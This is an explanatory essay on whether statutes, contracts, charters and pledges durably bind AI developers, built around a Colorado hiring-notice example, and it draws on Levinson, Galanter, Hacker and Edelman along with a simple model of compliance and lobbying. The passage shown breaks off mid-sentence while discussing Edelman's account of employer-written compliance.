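# Do legal rights and protections durably constrain AI developers?

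## What it means for a written right to bind an AI developer

Laws, contracts and company charters give people a growing number of rights against the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI). Depending on where they live, job applicants may have a right to be told that software helped reject them, and people in photographs may have a right to refuse the use of their faces. Authors may have a right to payment when a company copies their books. Most of the rules that mention AI by name are only a few years old. US state legislators introduced over 1,200 bills on AI in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to Curl and Rozenshtein's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026).

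Changing what a large company does is harder than passing a law, and making the change last is harder still. People who track these laws disagree about whether the rights in them keep binding powerful companies over the years or stay open to dispute as long as the companies have a reason to contest them. The disagreement is hard to follow without some legal vocabulary, most of which can be illustrated with one small right.

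### A rejected applicant in Colorado

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaced the state's first AI law and applies from 1 January 2027. It covers software that scores, ranks or sorts people in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and several other matters. Suppose an accountant in Denver applies for a job in February 2027. The employer runs every application through a ranking tool licensed from a software company, hers comes out near the bottom, and nobody calls her. The employer then has 30 days to send her a plain-language description of the decision and the tool's part in it.

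The accountant is the rights-holder, the person whom the right should serve. The software company is the developer, a company that builds an AI model or system, and the employer is the deployer, an organisation that uses such a system on or for other people. The accountant can claim nearly all her rights under the Act only from the deployer. The developer owes its customer written information about the tool's intended uses and known limitations, the kinds of data used to train it, and instructions for human review.

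The right affects the developer mainly through its sales. In *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, the law firm Fisher Phillips read the first draft of the state's detailed rules to mean that employers could not use a tool for Colorado hiring at all if its vendor could not produce the main reasons behind an individual result. That would seriously constrain a developer with many customers in Colorado.

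However, the letter goes out only if the tool counts as a cause of the rejection, and an employer can always reply that its recruiter read the application and would have turned it down anyway. National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) explains that, under the October 2026 draft of the rules, the tool is presumed to be a cause if the recruiter saw the ranking and the decision matched it, unless the employer shows otherwise.

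The accountant also has to notice that a letter is missing. The employer must tell applicants beforehand that it uses such a tool, but a prominent posting near the application form is enough. If she overlooks the posting and then hears nothing, she has little reason to suspect that software was involved and no complaint to make.

If she complains, only the state's attorney general can act on it. The Act gives her no right to sue over the letter, though she keeps her existing rights under discrimination law. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation if a fix seems possible and the violation is neither knowing nor repeated. The legislature set aside $46,190 for this work in the first budget year, assuming it would take 40% of one employee's time.

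Even a prompt and honest letter reaches the accountant only after the employer has decided. The accountant can then ask the employer to correct wrong data and to have a person reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". Under rules Colorado adopted on 19 November 2026, a company that refuses a human review on that ground must support the refusal with specific evidence, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). Whether the employer treats the next applicant differently probably depends on how many people ask and what the reviewers find.

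### Rights, duties and protections

Following the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld, lawyers usually treat a right in the strict sense as a claim that another party has a duty to meet. A "right" with no matching duty is an aspiration. If the accountant has a right to a letter, some identifiable party has a duty to send it.

A developer can also have a duty that is owed to no one in particular. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a Utah bill, which failed in 2026, that contained both duties of this kind and a right held by individuals. It would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, and it would have let whistleblowers sue. The plans and reports would have been owed to the public. Everyone would have benefited a little, but no single resident could have sued on the ground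 that a missing report was owed to her. A whistleblower would have had her own claim, which she could press, drop or settle as she liked.

Colorado's letter falls between the two, because it goes to the accountant but a public official decides whether anyone enforces it. That official is her proxy, someone who asserts a right for a holder who cannot assert it alone, as a parent does for a child.

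Some scholars think rights this narrow don't address the main problem. In *Position*, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) distinguish rights to an explanation or to contest a decision from a "power right", a collective entitlement to help set the goals and acceptable risks of AI systems. With only a right to an explanation, an accountant could learn why the tool marked her down but would have no say in how it ranks people.

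### Who can enforce a written promise

A private right of action lets an injured person sue without waiting for a regulator. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, an older federal statute on background reports, contains one. In *Kistler et al v. Eightfold AI Inc. Complaint* (2026), two rejected applicants use it to sue the developer Eightfold, which they allege secretly scored job-seekers from 0 to 5. As of early October 2026, the court had yet to rule on Eightfold's motion to dismiss, according to Mondaq's *Your Adverse-Action Workflow Starts Too Late*.

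When a regulator enforces a right, by contrast, it chooses which violations to pursue, as Colorado's attorney general will. Many statutes combine the two methods. Contracts, charters and pledges each have their own, usually smaller, group of people who can insist that the developer honor them.

| Where the promise is written | Who can enforce it | What the accountant could do |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Whoever the statute names: a regulator, the injured person, or both | Complain to the attorney general, or sue where the statute allows it |
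| Contract | The parties, as a rule | Nothing under the licence between employer and developer, since she did not sign it |
| Corporate charter | Mainly directors and shareholders | Nothing, unless she owns enough shares |
| Voluntary pledge | Nobody, merely because the company broke it | Protest, or take her custom elsewhere |

A contract can strongly protect the people who are party to it, which is why unions try to write limits on AI into collective agreements. It can also work against outsiders by shifting the cost of a violation to whichever company has less bargaining power. Statutes sometimes restrict this, as Colorado's Act does by voiding most clauses that would make a developer or deployer pay for the other's unlawful discrimination.

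Some AI companies, including Anthropic, are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh profit against a public benefit stated in the corporate charter. Under Delaware law, shareholders with a minimum stake can sue directors who fail to do this, but the members of the public who are supposed to benefit cannot.

A pledge binds least, because the company that made it can withdraw or reinterpret it. It still has some legal weight, since American regulators can treat a false public promise to consumers as a deceptive practice. But a developer's promise to be careful is open to the same objection that business lobbyists raised against a regulator's assurance in Colorado. The state's attorney general had assured companies that early enforcement would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated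 Decision-Making Technology Act*, replied for the US Chamber of Commerce that such a statement does not bind future enforcement decisions, and asked for at least twelve months' delay or a written rule.

State statutes are also vulnerable to preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would stop states from placing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, but would not affect state rules for deployers. Such a clause would put Utah's safety plans at risk, though the accountant's letter would probably survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 one of the bill's sponsors proposed "floor" preemption instead, which would override only state laws weaker than the federal standard.

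### Four tests

Arguments about whether a right "works" often go wrong because one person is looking at the statute book and another at the shop floor. Four tests keep the two apart:

- **On the books:** a valid text exists, and no legislature has repealed it and no court has struck it down.
- **In force:** its start date has passed, and it applies to this company and this conduct.
- **Enforced:** somebody with the power to act on violations does so, often enough that companies have to reckon with it.
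- **Obeyed:** companies actually do what the duty requires.

Two invented cases show how a right can pass one test and fail the next. In the first, a legislature enacts a notice law like Colorado's that starts in two years, then votes shortly before that date to delay it by another year. An applicant whom a tool rejects in the meantime cannot use her right, even though it has been enacted. Staged start dates are common, and the European Union's AI Act also has them. In the second case, a neighboring state's law already applies, but the only lawyer responsible for it also handles car-repair fraud and opens no AI case in three years, so employers who don't send the required notices pay no penalty.

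In a third state, a vigorous attorney general enforces the right and fines a national retailer $20,000. The retailer, which screens half a million applicants a year, pays the fine and continues to violate the right.

The tests do not strictly build on one another, because companies can obey a right that nobody enforces. A payroll company might send full and careful letters because its biggest client's lawyers insist on them. Ten years without a fine could therefore mean that everyone complies or that nobody has looked, and only a direct check on what companies do can show which.

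Colorado's law may soon be in force without being enforced. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026), issued in a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI, bars the attorney general from pursuing any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's expected request to block the law. The employer's duty still begins on 1 January. But the attorney general is the only enforcer, so if the court has not ruled by February, nobody could enforce the accountant's right to her letter. In late November xAI still had time to file its request and might not do so, as Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) points out.

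A right constrains a developer durably only if it keeps passing all four tests, through changes of government and changes of product.

### Settled law or permanent contest

According to what can be called the settlement view, well-designed law settles what firms may do. Companies need to plan, so once a rule is clear, binds their competitors too, and carries a penalty larger than the saving from breaking it, the cheapest course is to build it into the product and stop arguing. Compliance staff learn the rule, customers write it into their contracts, and after some years hardly anyone proposes undoing it. People who hold this view expect lawsuits at the start, because lawsuits establish exactly what a rule covers. When a right fails, they look for a fault in its design, such as a vague term or an enforcer without a budget, and think it can be fixed.

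Minnesota legislators voted 197 to 1 in May 2026 to ban AI "nudification", the making of fake nude images of real people. xAI sued days before the ban took effect, and a judge twice declined to block it, as the Minnesota Attorney General's Office reported in *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). These early rulings are not a final judgment, though, and few rights win such a large majority.

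On the contest view, a written right only starts a struggle that its supporters have to win repeatedly. Whether the right changes a company's conduct depends on many separate decisions, about definitions, budgets, start dates and whom to investigate, and the company can lobby or litigate over each. A developer has a large stake in these decisions and can contest them for decades, while a rejected applicant has a small stake and is involved only once. On this view it is naive to blame bad design, because the struggle also shapes the design. If a statute lacks a private right of action, somebody may well have fought to keep it out.

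There are many recent examples of this too. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that less than six months later an executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court. In October 2026, five months after Colorado's governor signed the new Act, the Chamber of Commerce asked for a delay, while EPIC, a privacy group, pressed for stronger rules in the same proceeding.

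The Fair Credit Reporting Act provides evidence for both sides. Mondaq describes how thoroughly American employers have absorbed it. Before rejecting someone over a background check, most personnel departments give notice, get written permission, provide a copy of the report and wait for a response. But the screen that now removes the most applicants is an algorithm that runs weeks earlier, and applicants get no letter and no way to correct the data. If the court in the Eightfold case decides that an algorithm's score is a consumer report, the Act's duties will extend to these algorithms, much as the settlement view would predict. If it decides otherwise, applicants will have to win back protections they had held for decades.

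Both views expect a fight in the first years, so early lawsuits are weak evidence for either. How companies behave once enforcement weakens is much stronger evidence. If they go on obeying after a regulator loses its budget or its interest, the law has settled at least part of the dispute. If obedience rises and falls with inspections and lawsuits, the contest view is closer to the truth. Comparing rights-holders also helps, because only some have bargaining power, meaning they can hurt the other side by withholding something it needs, such as labour or works. If similar texts protected those with and without bargaining power about equally, that would suggest that the protection comes from the text.

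Evidence about whether a written right binds a company is informative only when compliance is expensive, because a company will obey a right that costs it nothing whether or not the right binds it. Laws written for AI are also too new to show what happens over decades, so the only long record comes from older rights in fields such as wages and privacy.

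## Theory: why powerful actors keep to written limits

James Madison, one of the main designers of the US Constitution, held an early version of the contest view. In 1788 he explained to Thomas Jefferson why he opposed adding a bill of rights to the Constitution. Majorities had broken such "parchment barriers" in every state, he wrote, and a bill of rights was least effective when people most needed it. If a rebellion alarmed the public enough, he expected the government to suspend habeas corpus, the right to have a judge review one's detention, and "no written prohibitions on earth would prevent the measure". Another framer, Roger Sherman, doubted that a bill of rights had ever bound a ruler for more than a short time, unless the ruler had an interest in preserving it.

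Modern theory starts from Sherman's exception. Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, asks what could give powerful people a lasting interest in rules that get in their way. Levinson argues that court enforcement, the answer many lawyers would give, doesn't settle the question, because judges have no troops and a president's reason for obeying a court order still needs explaining. A constitution doesn't supply that reason either, since powerful people could ignore it too.

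Madison thought that rights could restrain officials who betrayed the public, because an angry majority would punish them, but that no similar force protected a minority's rights against the majority. He therefore put his hopes in the structure of government: a republic too large for any one faction to dominate, with branches that would guard their powers against one another. But the framers set out that structure in a written document too. Levinson points out that the plan works only if the people who make the decisions have an interest in respecting the right and the arrangement that put them in charge is itself hard to change, but Madison did not explain why either condition would hold.

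Levinson collects several ways a rule can become entrenched, meaning hard for its opponents to remove. He distinguishes entrenched rules from rules that have simply lasted. Laws against murder have lasted because nearly everyone wants them, so their age doesn't show that they would be hard to repeal. His evidence is a set of examples, almost all about governments. Statistical tests come from the record of older rights.

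### When any rule is better than none

Some rules hold because everyone benefits from having a shared rule. Drivers, for example, care far more about everyone keeping to the same side of the road than about which side it is. Levinson extends this idea to rules whose content people disagree about. An elite that would prefer to rule alone may still accept an election it has lost if the alternative is civil war. An existing arrangement is safer when agreeing on a new one would be harder or do more damage.

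Suppose twenty states require a notice like the Denver accountant's letter, each with its own wording, and the industry settles on one template that satisfies them all. Few software companies would care about the template's exact wording, but all of them would be worse off if companies stopped using it, because employers would have to check every product's notices separately. A template like that could last for decades with very little enforcement.

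However, coordination mostly protects the parts of a right that powerful actors lose little by respecting. Levinson observes that American politicians treat the constitutional text as binding on the minimum age of presidents and the length of their terms, but read it much more loosely when a lot is at stake. Colorado's Act similarly sets a firm deadline for the letter but a loose condition on human review. Coordination doesn't favour strict rules either, since a single federal standard would spare developers the trouble of fifty different ones even if it required almost nothing of them.

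People whom a rule protects also need to coordinate. Levinson draws on a model by the political scientist Barry Weingast, in which a government faces two or more groups of citizens and can safely abuse one if the others don't resist. The groups can protect themselves through a tacit pact, in which each resists abuses against the others and expects the same in return. They all have to recognise an abuse when it happens, and a written rule helps by stating the limits in advance. Elections also help people coordinate, because everyone learns the result at once and a government that ignores it gives its opponents a common signal to act.

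People with rights against AI developers seldom have such a pact. An illustrator whose drawings were used to train a model and an accountant whom a ranking tool rejected may both have a grievance against the same company, but neither is likely to stop using its products for the other's sake. Clear wording would help a little, since outsiders can recognise a missed deadline more easily than an inadequate review.

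### Dealing with the same people again

Two sides that deal with each other repeatedly can keep a bargain because each would retaliate if the other broke it. In Levinson's example, Democrats in government leave Republican speech alone, expecting Republicans to do the same when they hold power. This works if cooperation is valuable, both sides care enough about the future, they agree on what counts as cheating, and neither foresees a final round. Reputation extends the effect to outsiders, who decide whether to deal with someone based on how that person treats others.

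A developer that licenses a newspaper's archive will probably want next year's articles too, so it has a reason to pay what it owes. A hospital that catches a supplier misdescribing a diagnostic tool can cancel the contract and warn other hospitals.

This protects the accountant much less. A governing party has a reason to keep to limits because it may be in opposition four years later, but no developer expects to become a rejected job applicant. A developer's reputation helps her only if employers care how a tool treats the people it ranks, and some employers would rather buy a tool that reveals little.

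### Money already spent

People spend money and effort adapting to a rule, and much of that is wasted if the rule is removed. Political parties organise themselves around an electoral system and then resist changing it. Advocacy groups that have built legal expertise defend the power of the courts. Levinson compares this to moving house, which is harder after several decades in a place than after one year.

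In the same way, an AI developer might come to defend a rule it once opposed. Suppose it rebuilds its ranking tool to comply, so that the tool can produce the main reasons behind each result. If the rule were then repealed, the developer would not recover the cost, and rivals that had put off the work would benefit.

If that is right, a law is weakest between its enactment and its start date, when few companies have built anything to comply with it. A year's delay, such as the one the Chamber of Commerce sought in Colorado, would then save opponents a year of compliance costs and also prolong the period in which hardly anyone has a stake in the law.

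Companies can also invest in a rule's exceptions. If an employer has trained its recruiters to write down an independent reason for every rejection so that the hiring tool never counts as the cause, the employer has a stake in keeping that exception.

### Who is left to object

Rules can also change the balance between their supporters and opponents, which Levinson calls political feedback. The American tax deduction for mortgage interest created millions of homeowners, and a lending industry, with a reason to defend it. Limits on injury lawsuits weaken their opponents, because trial lawyers earn less and have less to spend on fighting the next limit. A town's smoking ban gains support over the years as some smokers quit and others move away, leaving residents who mostly like the ban.

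A private right of action has this kind of feedback effect because the lawyers who earn money from it will later oppose its repeal. Mandatory audits have the same effect on auditors. Few people earn their living from Colorado's Act, because it has a single enforcer and a tiny budget.

Bans can also remove their own opponents. If a ban on fake nude images drives the businesses that sell nothing else out of the market, fewer companies will be left to lobby against it. But a developer that withdraws from one state can still lobby Congress to preempt that state's law, unlike a smoker who leaves town over a smoking ban and can no longer vote there.

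Levinson is pessimistic about rules that depend on public enthusiasm. Large movements disperse after getting a reform passed, while industries that lose money from it keep working against it. He cites research on the US tax reform of 1986 and the farm law of 1996, where organised interests won back much of what they had lost. He argues that a climate law needs supporters who are indifferent to the environment and make money from the law. By the same reasoning, a right to human review would be safer if an industry profited from supplying the reviewers.

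Feedback can also favour the companies, because a developer that grows rich under weak rules has more to spend on keeping them weak. A rule also doesn't necessarily become more secure as it ages. The interests that produced it fade while it gains defenders, and Levinson sees no general way to tell which effect will be larger.

Louis Michael Seidman, who reviewed the article for Jotwell in 2012, accepted these mechanisms but argued that they would prevent tyranny and chaos with or without a constitution. For AI rights, this objection is only partly convincing. Some of the forces would exist without a written text, such as a hospital's power to cancel a contract, but others depend on one. Seidman himself credits the constitutional guarantee of free speech with creating large media companies that now have an interest in defending it. Similarly, far fewer auditors would have an interest to defend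 if no law required audits.

### Conscience

The explanations so far treat people as calculating. In *The Political Animal and the Ethics of Constitutional Commitment*, Josh Chafetz replied to Levinson that officials obey constitutions partly for moral reasons. He starts from Aristotle, who influenced the American framers, and argues that people who belong to a political community may feel obliged to accept its decision about the common good, even when it goes against them.

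Levinson doubted that moral obligation would be enough to keep powerful actors to written limits. Most laws carry penalties, which suggests that legislators don't rely on conscience alone. People can also break a rule out of conscience. Abraham Lincoln put saving the Union ahead of constitutional limits on the presidency, and many people still think he was right. An engineer who sincerely believes that a medical model will save thousands of lives might feel the same way about a rule requiring patients' consent.

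Conscience probably affects companies mainly through their employees. If a compliance manager refuses to sign a false report, breaking the rule becomes harder and riskier for the company, even though the law has not changed. Counting the cases whistleblowers bring therefore understates the value of protecting them. It is hard for outsiders, though, to tell conscience from fear of being caught.

### A company that obeys and lobbies

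The following example, with invented figures in millions of dollars, illustrates the calculating part of the theory. Following a rule costs a developer 50 a year, so breaking it saves *g* = 50. In any year the developer breaks the rule, a regulator catches it with probability *p* = 0.1. The developer then pays a fine of *F* = 200 and loses some customers' trust, which costs it *s* = 40 in every later year.

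How much those later years matter depends on the discount factor *d*, the value the company puts today on a dollar it will receive in a year. A secure company might have a *d* of 0.9. A start-up that could run out of cash by the spring might have a *d* of 0.7. The lost trust costs *ds* next year, *d*²*s* the year after, and so on, which adds up to *ds*/(1 − *d*). The company obeys if the expected cost of a year's breach is at least as large as the saving:

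*p*(*F* + *ds*/(1 − *d*)) ≥ *g*

At *d* = 0.9 the lost trust is worth 360, so the expected cost is 0.1 × (200 + 360) = 56. That exceeds 50, so the company obeys. At *d* = 0.7 the lost trust is worth only about 93, so the expected cost is about 29 and the company breaks the rule. The fine accounts for 20 of the expected cost in both cases. A legislature that relied on the fine alone would have to raise it to 500.

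So far this supports the settlement view. A patient company obeys even though the regulator would miss nine breaches in ten.

But the company can also lobby for the rule's repeal. Suppose a campaign costs *L* = 30 and has a probability *q* of achieving immediate and permanent repeal. For a company that obeys the rule, repeal saves *g* = 50 this year and every year after, which is worth *g*/(1 − *d*) today. The campaign is worth funding if *q* is greater than *L*(1 − *d*)/*g*. At *d* = 0.9, repeal is worth 500, so any chance above 6% is enough.

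The impatient company needs much better odds. If it obeyed the rule, repeal would spare it the full cost of obedience, and it would need odds of 18%. But it already breaks the rule, so repeal would spare it only the expected cost of being caught, which is at most about 29 a year. That raises the threshold to at least 31%. Patience therefore makes a company more likely to obey a rule and also more likely to want it repealed.

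| Illustrative case | Expected cost of a year's breach | Yearly cost of obeying | Does the company obey? | Chance of repeal at which lobbying pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient company (*d* = 0.9) | 56 | 50 | Yes | Above 6% |
| Impatient company (*d* = 0.7) | 29 | 50 | No | Above 31%, or higher |
| Patient company, chance of detection halved | 28 | 50 | No | Above 11%, or higher |
| Patient company, after building a system that makes obeying cheaper | 56 | 20 | Yes | Above 15% |
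| Impatient company, after building the same system | 29 | 20 | Yes | Above 45% |

Suppose the patient company campaigns for repeal every year, with a 10% chance of success each time. The rule then has about a 35% chance of surviving for ten years. The company obeys the rule in full until it is repealed, so an inspector would find no violations.

A larger fine gives the company more reason to obey, but it doesn't reduce what the company gains from repeal, because an obedient company never pays the fine. Investing in a system that cuts the yearly cost of obeying to 20 helps with both problems. Once the system is built, even the impatient company obeys, and lobbying is worthwhile only if it has a much better chance of success.

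Weak enforcement also makes repeal less attractive, because a company gains little from abolishing a rule it can safely ignore. This may well be why some rights have remained law for decades.

The example leaves out cost-sharing and competition. Ten companies could split the cost of a campaign through a trade association, which would lower the threshold for each patient member to 0.6%. But repeal also frees a company's rivals, and competition might force the company to pass much of the saving on to customers.

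But when a patient company faces an expensive rule, the rule's durability depends mostly on who keeps *q* low. That could be organised rights-holders, businesses that earn money from the rule, or companies that have already paid to comply and don't want their rivals to escape the cost. The accountant in Denver can't do much about *q* by herself.

### A promised outcome or a share in the decision

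People can keep *q* low by having a say in the decision. *Rights and Votes* (Levinson, 2012) compares protecting a vulnerable group through rights, which fix an outcome in advance, with protecting it through votes. Levinson uses "vote" broadly to mean any share in making decisions, such as a ballot, a seat on a jury or a veto.

From the 1930s, American labour law gave workers a vote through collective bargaining. After union membership began to fall in the 1960s, the federal government increasingly gave workers individual rights instead, on matters such as safety and discrimination. If an employer needs a union's consent before installing a ranking tool, the union has a vote. The accountant's right to a letter is an individual right. The "power right" that Mushkani, Berard and colleagues want for the public would be a vote in this sense.

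Many theorists expect votes to last longer than promises. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, whose work Levinson discusses, use this idea to explain why nineteenth-century Britain extended the vote to more people. The elite could have bought off an angry crowd by promising to share its wealth, but once the crowd went home, nothing would have forced the elite to keep its promise. The vote gave the poor a way to keep putting pressure on the elite.

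Levinson finds the argument incomplete. He asks why the poor would be strong enough to hold on to the vote if they are too weak to hold on to a promise. Black Southerners lost both after Reconstruction, with about equal ease. He writes that "no one seems ever to have explained" why votes should be more durable than promises, though he adds that recent work, including his own article from the year before, has begun to offer reasons.

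He illustrates the reasons in that article with a university department whose factions can't agree on whom to hire. The factions may all defer to an appointments committee, even when it picks someone most of them dislike, because otherwise they would fight endlessly and because each expects to win some of the time. A committee makes many decisions, and nobody knows in advance who will benefit from the next one, whereas a rule about a single appointment settles only one decision, and the factions can tell beforehand whom it favors.

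A joint committee of managers and workers that approved all new software might survive for the same reason. Management could lose a vote on cameras and win one on scheduling, whereas a ban on cameras would give it no wins to offset the loss. But if management expected to lose every vote, it would have as much reason to attack the committee as the ban.

Rights still serve some groups better than votes do. According to Levinson, they suit people who care intensely about one or two things and don't want to trade them away, and people too few to win any vote. Someone who refuses to let a company use her face is an example of the first kind. A veto could also protect a small group, but one strong enough to do so can block everyone else's decisions, and some observers blame mutual vetoes for the paralysis of Yugoslavia's federal government. Rights can also protect outsiders whom nobody intends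 to give a vote, such as the foreign detainees at Guantánamo Bay, to whom the US Supreme Court extended habeas corpus in 2008. Job applicants are outsiders too, and it is hard to imagine a workable vote for everyone who might apply to a company next year.

Rights still need some continuing source of power, as South Africa's transition from apartheid shows. The white minority's governing party first sought a veto over important decisions. When it failed to secure lasting power-sharing, it turned to a bill of rights that protected property. White South Africans were about 15% of the population and owned nearly 90% of the land. Levinson notes that even after giving up control of the government, they could credibly threaten to leave and take their wealth with them. Farmers had the most to fear because they couldn't take their land. People without votes can sometimes find other leverage, as the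 civil rights demonstrators did before the Civil Rights Act of 1964, but these examples don't show what happens to people who have nothing to withhold.

Drafters of company law also choose between rules about who must approve a decision, such as a shareholder vote, and bans on particular abuses. In *A Self-Enforcing Model of Corporate Law*, Kraakman and Black (1996) sought to protect outside investors in countries where courts and markets did little to restrain the people running companies. Their case study was a model statute they had helped develop for Russia. As Levinson describes their approach, they preferred approval rules to bans. They expected insiders to comply more readily with a voting requirement, but their article is a design proposal and can't show whether insiders actually complied more readily.

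The idea could apply to AI where regulators are weak. Suppose a law let an employer start using a ranking tool only after elected staff representatives had signed an approval. Anyone could check for the signature, whereas checking whether the tool was fair would take experts months. The representatives would also have their own reasons to insist on being asked. But someone would still need the power to stop an employer that went ahead without the signature, and staff representatives may not care much about outside applicants.

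### From governments to companies

Theories about governments start from the fact that no higher authority can enforce a government's promises. An AI developer is subject to a state that can fine it, seize its assets or close it down, so holding a developer to written limits looks much easier than holding a government to them, which was Madison's problem.

Holding a developer to written limits is easier only if the state keeps enforcing them. Governments often can't commit themselves to being tough. Levinson's standard example is that governments fail to convince banks they won't be rescued. A government whose hospitals and tax offices all ran on one developer's software would have similar trouble credibly threatening to shut that developer down. A right against a large developer therefore depends on both the company's commitment to obey and the state's commitment to enforce, and lobbying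 can weaken the state's commitment without the company breaking its own.

Unlike governments, companies can also leave. In another of Weingast's theories, competition among the states of a federation protects property and markets, because a state that regulates heavily loses business to its neighbours. The same competition is a threat to people who want protection from a company, though how serious a threat depends on what the law covers. Colorado's duties apply to Colorado hiring, so a developer that moved its offices to Texas would still have to comply unless it gave up its Colorado customers. It would give them up if the rule cost more each year than they brought in, but a state with ten times as many customers could impose the same rule without losing the developer.

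The effect of a developer's departure depends on who holds the right. A job applicant may be glad to see a ranking tool disappear, but patients who rely on a diagnostic tool probably would not be, and some might join the campaign for repeal.

Levinson argues that powerful people put up with a legal system that constrains them because they also need it, an argument that applies better to companies than to governments. A developer relies on courts to enforce its contracts and protect its trade secrets, so openly defying a court order would usually harm it more than respecting any single right would. But this reliance protects the courts much better than it protects the particular rights they enforce, because a company can obey every judgment against it while campaigning against the law behind the judgment.

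## Theory: how written rights lose force

A right can lose its force in at least eight ways other than repeal, and most of them attract less attention. The table sorts them by which of the four tests the right fails first. All the examples are invented.

| How the right weakens | What happens | First test it fails | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeal | A legislature removes the text | On the books | A new majority abolishes a notice law |
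| Preemption | Federal law displaces the state's rule | On the books | Congress bars states from requiring safety plans |
| Narrowing | A legislature keeps the right but cuts the people, conduct or remedies it covers | On the books, for whatever it cuts | An amendment exempts employers with fewer than 500 staff |
| Delay | A legislature or regulator postpones the start date | In force | Applicants must wait until 2029 for their letters |
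| Grandfathering | The rule exempts systems already on the market | In force, for those systems | A ranking tool sold before the start date never has to produce reasons |
| Drift | Circumstances change while the text stays the same | In force, usually | A law on video interviews misses software that scores chat messages |
| Reinterpretation | A court or agency reads the same words to cover less | In force | A judge rules that a ranking is not a "decision" |
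| Starved enforcement | The enforcer lacks money, staff or will | Enforced | The only lawyer on AI cases leaves and nobody replaces her |
| Symbolic compliance | Companies adopt policies and paperwork but don't change their conduct | Obeyed | A recruiter "reviews" each ranking in four seconds and never alters one |

Some proposed rights are withdrawn before they become law, so none of the tests apply to them. The European Commission proposed a directive that would have made it easier to prove fault in lawsuits over AI, then withdrew it in October 2025 (Burnat and Davidson, 2026, *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*).

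In *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (2004), the political scientist Jacob Hacker used the idea of drift to explain changes in American social policy. Most of the big programmes survived, but jobs became less secure and families changed, so the programmes covered a smaller share of the risks people faced. Hacker thought this was partly deliberate, because opponents who couldn't abolish a programme could still block the updates it needed. The Fair Credit Reporting Act will have drifted in much the same way if the court in the Eightfold case decides that an algorithm's score is not a consumer report.

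A right can weaken through drift even while it passes all four tests. If prices double and the minimum wage stays the same, the law is still on the books, in force, enforced and obeyed, but the wage buys half as much.

James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen suggest in *Explaining Institutional Change* (2010) that the method opponents use depends on whether a rule's defenders can block changes to the text, and on how much discretion people have in interpreting and enforcing the rule. Opponents replace a rule outright when its defenders are weak and its wording leaves little discretion. When the defenders are strong but discretion is wide, opponents leave the text alone and let the rule drift. Colorado's Act gives a single official wide discretion over enforcement, so if companies can't get it repealed, neglect is the likely outcome.

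### Settling the cases they would lose

*Why the “Haves” Come Out Ahead* (Galanter, 1974) explains how a right can weaken in court even if no judge is biased. It distinguishes "repeat players", such as an insurance company that defends thousands of similar claims, from "one-shotters", such as an injured driver who sues once. The driver cares about the money at stake in her case. The insurer also cares about the rule that courts will apply to the next thousand drivers, and it can accept losing any single case.

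A settlement usually sets no precedent, so an insurer can settle cases that might produce an unfavourable rule and go to trial when the facts are on its side. Claimants settle because they need the money and don't expect to be in court again. After some years, most of the precedents favour the insurer.

Suppose ten rejected applicants separately sue a developer over whether its scores legally count as consumer reports. The developer's lawyers expect to lose seven of the cases, so they settle those for $30,000 each and win the other three. The developer has spent $210,000 plus legal fees, and an eleventh applicant's lawyer will find three precedents in its favour and none against it.

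Galanter takes a real example from Stewart Macaulay's research on car manufacturers, whose dealers could sue them under a federal law requiring good faith. A manufacturer could afford to spend $40,000 on lawyers for a case it could have settled for $10,000, because the ruling would guide its dealings with every other dealer. Manufacturers could also settle with the dealers who had the strongest facts.

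But choosing cases well may matter less than Galanter's argument implies. The US government, the largest repeat player, appealed to the Supreme Court in only a tenth of the cases where it could have, while its opponents appealed in nearly half. It won about 70% of the appeals it brought, only slightly more than the two-thirds that appellants won in general. Its advantage was much bigger when the other side appealed, which suggests that its expertise and standing with the justices helped more than its selectiveness.

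Repeat players also benefit from writing the standard contracts, keeping records with future lawsuits in mind, and lobbying over the rules. They learn which rules will reach everyday practice (Galanter's word is "penetrate") and can concede the others. Even a claimant who wins may get nothing. In a survey of 195 successful plaintiffs in Manhattan's small claims courts, only half of those with a judgment collected it, compared with 82% of those who had settled.

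Galanter offered all this as conjecture, and scholars still disagreed about it 25 years later. *The Two Motifs of “Why the Haves Come Out Ahead”* cites a large body of research in which repeat players do better. *A Classic at 25* objects that nobody has shown that repeat play itself matters in litigation. The objection has some merit, because much of the research compares organisations with individuals, and organisations usually also have more money and better lawyers.

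Weaker parties sometimes have repeat players on their side too. Colorado's attorney general can pursue many companies over the same question and choose which case to bring first, so the accountant in Denver has a repeat player acting for her, though one with a very small budget. Claimants' lawyers can also share information about settlements, which makes it harder for a company to buy silence case by case.

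### Paperwork that courts accept

The sociologist Lauren Edelman argues that American workplaces remained so unequal fifty years after the Civil Rights Act of 1964 because employers gradually came to decide what the law required of them. Waldman (2020) sets out her argument in *Privacy Law's False Promise*.

The process starts with a vague statute. Congress banned employment discrimination without defining it or telling courts how to recognise it. Personnel managers and company lawyers had to work out how to comply, and because their job was to protect the employer, they focused mainly on the risk of being sued. They wrote policies, ran training, appointed diversity officers and set up complaint procedures, and other companies copied them. An employee who believed she had suffered discrimination now took her complaint to someone who worked for the company. If she sued anyway, the company's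 lawyers used its procedures as a defence.

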